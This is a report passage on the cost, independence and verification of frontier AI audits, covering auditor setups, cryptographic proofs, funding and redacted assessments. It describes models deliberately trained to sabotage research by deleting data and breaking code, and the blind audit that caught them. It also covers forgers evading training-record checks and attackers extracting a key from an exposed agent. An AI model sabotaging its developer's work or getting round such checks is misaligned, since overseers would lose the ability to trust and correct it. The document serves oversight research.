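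*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes AI auditors that looked for illegitimate shortcuts in answers to science problems. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models'. It may have been lenient with itself, but its solutions may also have contained fewer shortcuts, since the other two auditors flagged only 21.6% of them. The researchers still sensibly stopped using models to audit their own work.

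Using auditors from several developers is a better safeguard. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a project in which Claude both wrote and audited the instructions for a system of AI agents. The researchers then gave a public sample with planted errors to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each model missed different errors, but together they found them all. However, planted errors in a small sample may be easier to find than real ones. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) warns that a group of models can still share a bias, and that a model from another developer is not automatically a good auditor.

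Using several AI auditors and judges also costs more. In Anthropic's Petri tests, five auditors each ran 111 scenarios on every target, and five judges scored every transcript. That produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores per target, compared with 111 of each with one auditor and one judge.

Developers can also check each other. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own tests on the other's public models. A competitor brings different models and methods, but it has a commercial interest in the result and may want favorable treatment in return.

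In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds tools for testing AI, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic wanted people to see the results as neutral. The handover makes the software more independent, but its users still have to choose a model to act as the auditor. If an outside body chooses a model made by the developer it is auditing, it depends on that developer for its main tool, and perhaps for the credits to run it.

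### What human spot checks can repair

A blind test at Anthropic shows how much a person can add to an automated audit in a short time. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two harmless models and ran an automated audit that produced about 2,100 transcripts. The AI auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

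Two hours of labor at $150 an hour would cost $300. The approach worked because the AI auditor had detected the sabotage in individual transcripts but left it out when summarizing thousands of them. All five models behaved somewhat erratically, so the average scores of the two models that sabotaged more subtly did not stand out.

The test was easy in one important respect, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit. In some transcripts, they openly mentioned a plan to sabotage Anthropic. The human auditor also did this kind of work for Anthropic's real audits, so someone less experienced might have needed longer.

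To find problems that the AI judge missed altogether, a person has to read a random sample of the transcripts it rated as harmless, because those problems won't appear among the highest-scoring transcripts. If 100 sampled transcripts contain no problems, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the rest do. In a set of 2,000, about 60 transcripts could still be bad.

This is much more expensive than following up on high scores. Petri's transcripts are often tens of thousands of tokens long. Reading 20,000 tokens takes about an hour, so the sample of 100 would cost $15,000. People also have to read in context to avoid the kind of mistake the credulous AI readers made in METR's investigation.

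Auditors cannot find behavior by reading transcripts if it never appears in them, so some of the time saved by automation is probably better used inventing new scenarios than reading more transcripts.

### Sharing test results

Auditors could also save money by not repeating each other's tests. The EvalEval Coalition's article on Hugging Face describes a developer, a university, an audit organization and a journalist who all pay to test overlapping models on the same tasks. If each ran PaperBench once on the same agent, they would spend $38,000 in total, while a single shared run would cost $9,500.

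Evaluators often can't use each other's results because only the scores are published, without the prompts, scaffold or transcripts. The coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for recording all of these. It includes software that checks whether a record is complete and correctly structured, and converters for logs from popular testing tools. Dozens of contributors have added results to a public collection. A group that finds a full PaperBench record there could spend its $9,500 on a new variation of the test.

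The coalition claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shrinking tests combined. This seems too optimistic for agent tests, because that would only halve the cost, and the best general method for shrinking them already saves at least as much. Reuse is more valuable for tests that involve training models, where shrinking barely works.

Publishing test results helps less with a new model, because no earlier results exist and someone has to pay for the first test. But some expensive parts of a test don't depend on the model. For example, testers can reuse measurements of how long human experts took on a task, as long as the task doesn't change. However, publishing everything can spoil a test if later models train on the solutions.

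Sharing also spreads mistakes. An agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of one customer-service test, according to the coalition. Anyone who reused scores from that test would have inherited the error. Detailed records make such errors easier to find. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard discovered from its logs that one scaffold was leaking test data, and removed the scaffold in December 2025.

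AI auditors can help check the tests themselves, though not reliably. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used them to look for flaws in 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology test. Experts had already revised 17 of the tasks. Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly matched 45.8% of the experts' findings, or 66.7% when it also saw summaries of what agents had done on the tasks. It reported more than 100 possible flaws in each setup, so a person would still have had many to check.

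An auditor that relies on someone else's run has not independently verified the model, even if the test is flawless. If ten organizations cite the same run, only one of them has tested the model. A second auditor can read the shared transcripts, grade them again and correct the score, but it has to trust the first tester that the transcripts came from the named model and that nobody left out unfavorable ones.

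## Checking AI computations by sampling and cryptographic proof

A second auditor would have to take less on trust if it could confirm for itself that a transcript came from the model named on it. Blockchains allow a similar kind of checking, in which full nodes rerun a block's transactions and light clients check proofs or random samples. Versions of these methods now exist for AI, but they only work on claims that have an exact answer.

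### Claims with an exact answer

Auditors can't check the claim that a model is safe against exact rules, the way a blockchain's full nodes check a block. Two careful auditors can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was deceiving anyone, and more computing power won't settle the disagreement.

Some narrower claims about AI have a right answer. A model is a program, so "this model wrote this reply" is either true or false once someone fixes the weights, the prompt and the program's random choices. "This training run used this data and this much computing" is also either true or false, although the record of the run is enormous.

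Another difference is that anyone can download a blockchain, while AI developers rarely share their weights and training data. Most of the methods therefore start with a commitment, in which the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights or the training record, much as a block's header carries a fingerprint of its transactions. Outsiders can't work out the weights from the fingerprint, and the developer can't swap in different weights later without causing a mismatch.

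### Repeating parts of a training run

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program measures the model's errors on a batch of data and calculates the gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce those errors. A checker could repeat the whole run, but that would take about as much computation as the original.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking a training run by repeating only parts of it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and lists the batches used in between. The checker loads one set of saved weights, trains on the same batches and compares the result with the next saved set. Results vary slightly between runs even when the trainer is honest, so the checker accepts differences within a fixed tolerance. A trainer with secret data can publish fingerprints (hashes) of it and reveal only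 the batches the checker asks for.

The checker also tests whether the starting weights look random. Otherwise, someone could steal a finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start.

Suppose a share *s* of the segments between saves is false, and the checker repeats *k* segments chosen at random. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance of catching the trainer as at least:

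1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of catching one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost certain | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

How much of its training record a developer must falsify depends on what it is hiding. A developer that used forbidden data from start to finish would have to falsify most of the record. But one hiding a single stretch of training could leave it out, and the only false segment would then be the one where the weights suddenly jump.

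Jia and colleagues therefore had the checker repeat the segments with the largest weight changes, where such a jump should show up. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that forgers could influence which segments the checker picked and hide errors within the tolerance. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version until researchers understand training better.

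Random selection prevents a forger from influencing which segments are checked, provided the trainer commits to the record first. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the random numbers from something that does not yet exist when the trainer commits, such as the next block on a blockchain. But random selection will usually miss a single false segment, as the table shows.

### What the spot checks cost

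The trainer has to store the saved weights, and the checker has to repeat the training segments between saves. Saving more often raises the trainer's storage costs but shortens each segment the checker has to repeat. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and each save takes up 10 terabytes. At $100 per terabyte, as for the drive Buterin priced in 2021, storing each save would cost $1,000.

| Number of segments | Storage, paid by the developer | 300 checks, paid by the checker |
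|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 million | $30 million |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $3 million |
| 100,000 | $100 million | $300,000 |

If the developer saves few checkpoints during training, only a very rich checker could afford to check the run. Saving many brings the cost of checking down to no more than that of the lightest kind of audit, but storage then costs the developer as much as the training did. The combined cost is lowest at about 5,500 segments, where the developer and the checker each pay about $5.5 million. If just one segment is false, the checker has to repeat 95% of the run, at a cost of $95 million, for a 95% chance of finding it.

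Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by having the checker choose segments during training. After each pass through the data, the trainer commits to its record, learns which segments the checker wants, and deletes the rest. The checker must not fix the total number of checks in advance, because a trainer who had already faced all of them would know that the rest of the training would not be inspected.

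The experiments used very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The full method took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, because the checker first trained a reference model to learn what honest training looks like statistically. The spot check of each submission took less than 1.5 seconds and caught most of the cheating. The statistical tests required far more computation but were less useful, because some fabricated runs looked as normal as honest ones on every test.

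Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a way to check a trainer's honesty with less computation. Models temporarily perform better on data they have just been trained on, so a checker can test whether a saved model does unusually well on the batches listed just before it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that this test could not reliably detect data that the trainer added but did not list.

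Liu and Sharma's own method moves the checking onto the developer's computers. A program records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, which prevents the developer from changing them between steps, and it repeats a random 1% of the steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. An outside auditor can then check the resulting certificate on a single processor core. This check costs auditors far less than repeating segments of training themselves, but the developer would pay up to $19 million more on a $100 million run.

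In tests that spread the tampering evenly over the run, the method caught nearly all attempts to tamper with enough data to matter. If a developer instead tampered with a single step, the program would have a 1% chance of repeating that step.

The working version also relies on a scrambled program that the trainer supposedly can't alter or imitate. A frontier developer would have the program on its own machines and would have plenty of engineers to study it. The method is therefore a poor fit for AAL-4 audits, where the auditor assumes that a well-funded company is trying to cheat.

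*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses outside checkers when a customer pays another company to adapt an existing model. A committee repeats random parts of the work and compares gradients, with a tolerance based on how much honest results differed across ten graphics cards. With fixed settings, the committee wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work and caught every attack in the tests. The checks added 14.3% to the total computation.

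A majority of the committee has to be honest, and the company puts down a deposit that it loses if caught cheating. If the checks have only a 3% chance of exposing cheating, the deposit must be more than 33 times what the company would gain from it. A deposit that large could work for a small fine-tuning job, but is hard to imagine for a frontier developer whose gain might run to billions of dollars.

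### Finding training runs that nobody declared

An auditor who confirms that a training record is genuine still doesn't know whether the developer trained another model in secret. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed inspecting the chips to find out.

Software built into a chip would pause it at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory and record a fingerprint of the copy. An inspector who later found that fingerprint could demand the record of the training that produced it. The inspector and the developer would then repeat parts of the training run on computers they both trusted, which would have no outside connection so that the developer's data would not leak. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards to stop developers from training on hidden ones.

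The number of inspections follows from the same sampling arithmetic. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly trains a model using about 10²⁵ operations. To finish in a month, it needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have saved at least one by the end of the month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run:

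ln(0.10) ÷ ln(1 − 0.036) ≈ 63

Shavit estimates that inspecting 771 chips a year, or just over 60 a month, gives a 90% chance of catching a large training run. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they use fewer chips. Finding one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 24,300 inspections a year.

Shavit also estimated that catching a 10²⁵-operation run anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. At $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year each, they would cost about $70 million a year, which only governments are likely to pay.

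The design still has serious gaps. Chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell it apart from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Inspectors who find a suspicious fingerprint also have to rule out a forged training record, the same problem that Fang and colleagues described. A government or large company might spend more on a forgery than the original training cost.

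### Repeating a model's replies

Checking a model's reply takes far less computing than checking a training run. With the weights, the prompt and the random choices, an auditor can run the model again and compare the text. The main difficulty is that two computers running the model correctly may produce different text because they round numbers differently.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives similar examples in the number formats that AI chips use.

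A language model needs billions of such additions, split among many processors. The order of the additions can depend on the type of chip and on how many other customers are using the model. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but *TOPLOC* (2025) warns that they can build up over a long calculation. When two possible next words have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

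*DiFR* (2025) explains that an auditor can repeat a computation once and compare the results exactly if both runs use the same type of chip and the same software, and the software always adds numbers in the same order. If the chips or software differ, the auditor needs a statistical test that tolerates honest differences. That tolerance may also let through a slightly altered model, just as it can let through errors in a training record.

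*TOPLOC* describes a test of this kind. The company running the model sends a compact summary of the model's internal activity with each reply, and a checker who has the model reruns it and looks for an approximate match. Each check costs roughly as much as one extra run, so repeating the invented audit's 4,000 runs with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about another $106,000.

Many universities and non-profits can afford this, but they need the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. To check a closed model, an auditor would have to repeat the runs on the developer's premises or rely on special hardware.

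*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hardware for these checks. A customer chooses which parts of a fine-tuning job or a model's reply to check, and a protected area of the chip repeats them and compares the results with the recorded ones. The customer never sees the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that such hardware is fast but requires people to trust its manufacturer.

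### Settling disputes with a referee

*Verde* (2025) adapts another method used in rollups. Two or more companies do the same computation, and if their results agree, the customer accepts them. If the results disagree, a referee finds the first step at which they differ and repeats only that step, so the referee needs very little computing. The method works as long as at least one company is honest.

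Differences in rounding would often make honest companies disagree, so *Verde* includes software called RepOps that makes different machines produce identical results. The companies also have to be independent in practice, because otherwise they might collude, or suffer the same fault if they rent space in the same data center.

The customer has to pay for the whole computation at least twice, which would add only $106,000 to the cost of the 4,000 test runs but another $100 million to the cost of the training run. The second company would also need the weights or the training data, and a frontier developer is unlikely to give either to a competitor. A referee is better suited to open models, or to a customer who owns the model and only rents the computers.

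### Proving a reply without handing over the weights

Validity proofs like those used for blockchain blocks let a checker verify a model's reply without having the model's weights. The checker needs only the proof, the prompt, the reply and the fingerprint of the weights.

Checking can be much quicker than computing because most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To test a claimed answer, a checker can multiply both sides of the equation by the same random column of 1,000 numbers, which takes three million. A wrong answer will almost never pass this test. Many proof systems use a related shortcut called sumcheck, and for other operations they confirm that each result appears in a table of valid answers.

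The prover has much more work to do. Xia and colleagues point out that AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and these values can take up far more space than the model. To prove one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights, one system had to allocate about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, one layer at a time.

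Proving has nevertheless become much faster. The table compares four systems, using figures from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Each ran on a single graphics card, but the comparison is rough because the cards and the amount of text differed.

| System | Weights in the model | Proving time per token | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | Under 200 kB |
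| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 0.023 seconds | 135 MiB |
| Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 seconds | 18.8 MB |

Solberg's system, Sable, proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds at a cost of 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core, so an ordinary laptop could do it. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so whoever makes the proof bears nearly all of the cost.

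Sable does not hide the weights completely. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is meant for open models. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, does hide the weights, but Solberg notes that it works on stretches of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the token that follows each stretch. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

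Both systems also have to replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a sample of Wikipedia text, Sable's version chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two standard tests, its accuracy was within about two percentage points of the original's for newer models. Because the two versions can differ, a proof about the whole-number version doesn't guarantee anything about the original. If a developer wants its proofs to apply to the public product, it has to offer customers the whole-number version.

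### What proofs could do for an audit

Proofs could solve part of the problem with shared test results. The first tester could attach a proof to each transcript so that others could confirm the named model produced it. If both sides also agreed on the tasks and the random choices in advance, the tester could not run a task ten times and publish only the best result. The proof would not cover the websites and software an agent used, so a dishonest tester could still feed the model false information.

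If the 41- to 50-fold overhead also applied to Fable 5.2, proving all 4,000 runs would cost between $4.4 million and $5.3 million. This estimate may be too high, because the price of a run includes the developer's profit. It may also be too low. Solberg's longest test covered 16,384 tokens, but agents' transcripts can contain millions, and part of the work quadruples each time the text doubles in length.

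With sampling, the tester could commit to all 4,000 transcripts and then prove only 300 chosen at random, for about $330,000 to $400,000. If 1% of the transcripts were fake, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Researchers have also applied sampling within a single reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves only some of a model's layers. Its developers ran it once on a model with 70 billion weights. Proving eight of a model's 80 layers would find a single false layer 10% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further and reveals only the values along a path through the model. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion weights, but the guarantee is weaker because most of the computation remains unchecked.

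*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof designed for auditors. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. The developer then runs the test and proves the score without revealing the weights. The same method could prove how a model scored on a set of harmful requests, though people would still have to decide whether those requests were a good measure of safety.

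For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds per 512 tokens, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. At that rate, proving a test with a million tokens would take about three days on one graphics card. This speed is practical for short questions and answers but would be far too slow for tests in which frontier agents work for hours.

Proving that a model was trained as claimed is not yet feasible. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost around $100 billion.

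### Which method fits which claim

| Claim | Method | Who bears most of the cost | What the checker needs or trusts | Readiness for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This training record is genuine" | Repeating random segments | Developer and checker | Saved weights, data and similar chips, or a tamper-proof program | Tested on models with up to 2 billion weights |
| "We did no other large training run" | Chip records and inspections | Governments and developers | A full list of chips and secure built-in software | A design with open problems |
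| "This model wrote this reply" | Running the model again | Checker | The weights, plus matching chips and software for an exact comparison | Practical if the auditor gets access |
| "This model wrote this reply" | Referee | Whoever pays for the second computation | One honest company and identical arithmetic | Needs a second company with the weights |
| "This model wrote this reply" | Validity proof | Developer | A fingerprint of the weights and sound cryptography | Works on large open models, but only for short texts |
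| "This model got this score" | Validity proof, with questions chosen after the commitment | Developer | The same, plus a good choice of questions | Main operations tested at 13 billion weights |
| "This model is safe" | No exact check | Auditor | Tests, access and expert judgment | Depends on the quality of the audit |

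## Who pays for audits and how many independent auditors there are

Judging whether a frontier model is safe still requires people. In late 2026, only a few organizations outside the developers have the staff and access to attempt it, and most are small non-profits.

### The main testers and auditors

METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents in August, announced that month that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of an October CNBC report. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. But METR had sought much less in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which requested about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

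METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. At $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 50 people would cost $15 million, so $71 million would pay them for more than four years. Money is probably no longer what keeps METR small. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

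Developers employ many of the people METR might want. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is more than seven times METR's entire staff, and three of the companies said the count was too low.

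| Organization | What it does | Size or recent funding |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models, investigates incidents and assesses developers | Under 50 full-time staff; about $71 million committed in six months |
| Vals AI | Sells tests of how models perform in particular industries | About 30 staff, up from eight this year; raised $40 million in August |
| Epoch AI | Researches AI progress and builds difficult tests | $22.7 million grant in October |
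| FAR.AI | Tests whether models manipulate people | $500,000 grant for such tests |
| Apart Research | Runs a six-month project on manipulation | $200,000 grant |

Epoch AI's figure comes from its *Support us* page, and the last two come from Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organization. Not all of this money pays for audits, because Vals AI and Epoch AI mainly build and run tests, which are only one part of an audit.

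Apollo Research and Transluce do work closer to METR's. Big consultancies are also entering the field. Anthropic plans to use staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and check whether its models behave in line with human values. Accenture has far more staff than any of the non-profits, but it is less clear how many of its staff understand frontier models.

Governments have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best established. The EU's AI Office has the power to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity, according to Founders Pledge, so donors are paying non-profits to develop tests for it. In the United States, METR belongs to a consortium organized by NIST, the federal standards agency.

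These bodies have financial ties to one another. METR's website lists the AI Security Institute among its donors, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the AI Office. A flaw in METR's methods could affect a government's conclusions as well as METR's own.

Some tests also need expensive materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator, Canal, who wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have had to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost up to $1 million, more than the top estimate for an AAL-1 audit. A frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws.

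### Who can stop the money

An auditor that depends on one funder has a reason to please that funder. Developers, donors, governments and insurers could all pay for audits, and each could pressure an auditor in a different way.

| Source of support | Who can withdraw it | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer | The contract |
| Free credits from the developer | The developer | The terms attached to the credits or to model access |
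| Donations | The donors | Any access agreement with the developer |
| Public money or a levy | The government or legislature | The law or the public contract |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurance contract, which could keep findings private |

The simplest arrangement is for developers to pay auditors themselves. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because, it says, the work is urgent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that small assessors can easily come to depend on a single company. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it.

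A rule against tying the fee to the result, like the one in Illinois, only partly solves this problem. The auditor may still want next year's contract, and some of its staff may hold shares in a developer they used to work for or want a job there later. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing which found that incentives like these bias findings in management's favor.

Donations avoid most of this. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a group of donors that provided about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). But donors can lose interest, and some recipients depend heavily on a single donor. Coefficient Giving, for example, has given Epoch AI about $34.6 million since March 2025, two-thirds of it in the October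 grant.

An auditor's ties can also make its findings easier to dismiss. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People who distrust that movement may also distrust the evaluators' audits, however careful they are.

Public money would spread the cost of audits. Anthropic has said that in the long term, funding should come from "pooled or government sources". One way to do this is to have every developer pay a levy into a common fund. A public body would then choose and pay the auditors, so a developer couldn't stop paying an auditor that had criticized it. The levy could be small compared with developers' revenue. Auditing six developers costs up to $17 million a year under the middle estimate in the section on audit prices, and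 OpenAI takes in that much about every two hours.

Government funding carries a different risk, since a new administration can cut the budget or lose interest in the findings. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves, so a federal levy seems unlikely soon.

After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businesspeople founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now covers cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie use TÜV as a model for creating trusted AI auditors before a disaster happens.

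An insurer wants an accurate audit because it pays when something goes wrong, but it pays only up to the policy limit. If a policy covers $1 billion and an AI system causes $50 billion of damage, other people bear the remaining $49 billion. The insurer therefore has little reason to pay for an audit strict enough to prevent the largest disasters, which are the main concern of frontier AI audits. Boilers were easier to insure because the damage from one explosion was limited.

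### A theft of free credits

Free credits are a gift in kind, and they can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In March 2026, thieves stole a key that let software use AI models on METR's account. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. That was 50% more than the value of the credits used in the investigation at OpenAI, and as much as Coefficient Giving granted Epoch AI for computing in July.

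METR (2026) traced the theft to a researcher's personal cloud server, where the researcher ran AI agents through an app that AI had largely written. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a bug silently turned the login off. The attackers found the exposed app, probably by searching newly registered websites, and asked an agent on it for the key.

METR took weeks to notice, partly because its own tests use so many tokens that heavy traffic and strange error messages seemed normal. Paying for usage ordinarily helps catch waste and theft, but METR had free credits, so no bill drew its attention and nothing capped the spending. It also had no way to set a limit on that key.

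In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent fake messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. Around the same time, an outside researcher found a flaw in one of METR's websites that could expose some confidential model data. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered the flaw, and it believes they got no sensitive information in either incident.

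These attacks show why deeper access makes auditing more expensive. An auditor that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, so it needs good security before a developer can reasonably trust it. METR has since hired a security lead, plans to hire a full-time security engineer, and gets more help from an outside security firm.

At $150 an hour, two full-time security staff would cost $600,000 a year. That is about 4% of METR's 2024 contributions but 60% of a $1 million budget, such as the smallest of the ten bodies imagined in the first section would have. Security costs could therefore exclude small auditors even if developers gave them unlimited credits.

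Secrecy also limits checks within an audit organization. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved learn about the most sensitive non-public models, and they use codenames to discuss them. This reduces the risk of leaks but prevents most of their colleagues from catching their mistakes.

### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

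METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that a well-funded auditor can learn a lot, though the public may see little of it. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could easily be 1.3 or three times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

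Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of how it used computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to a METR summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). The two Anthropic employees who knew most about the subject met METR often. METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages.

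Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

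In its report on the model Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had already estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR added scores for unreleased models and got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can test only the public models, but the difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty, so they don't have to take much on trust on this point.

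They have to take much more on trust about what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but thezvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in its conclusion. Another expert might have read the evidence differently, since METR says that much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

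There are still reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. Its team had not expected a large acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have gone looking for one. It also saw only very weak evidence in informal polls where Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot, though less than twofold. In the unpublished version, it gave a central estimate just under twofold and called a speedup above twofold plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR used private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

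In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration in AI development overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders needed access to the private version of the report to discover how it differed from the public one.

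Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

This is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a second auditor bound by the same confidentiality terms. If the second auditor reached a similar conclusion, readers could be much more confident in the result without learning any secrets. thezvi supports another suggestion, that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Either approach requires people who can judge the evidence.

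### Would competing auditors go easy on developers?

Having more auditors would help with second opinions, but Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, argues that it could make audits worse if developers get to choose among them. He is criticizing a plan by the non-profit Fathom for licensed "independent verification organizations", which has influenced California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act. Under this plan, the government sets safety standards and licenses the organizations, and certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits.

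In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects developers to pick the auditors that are quickest and cheapest and apply only the minimum rules. He compares them with the agencies that banks paid to rate packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified these agencies too. If an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. Strict agencies would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ones came years later and were never large enough to threaten their survival.

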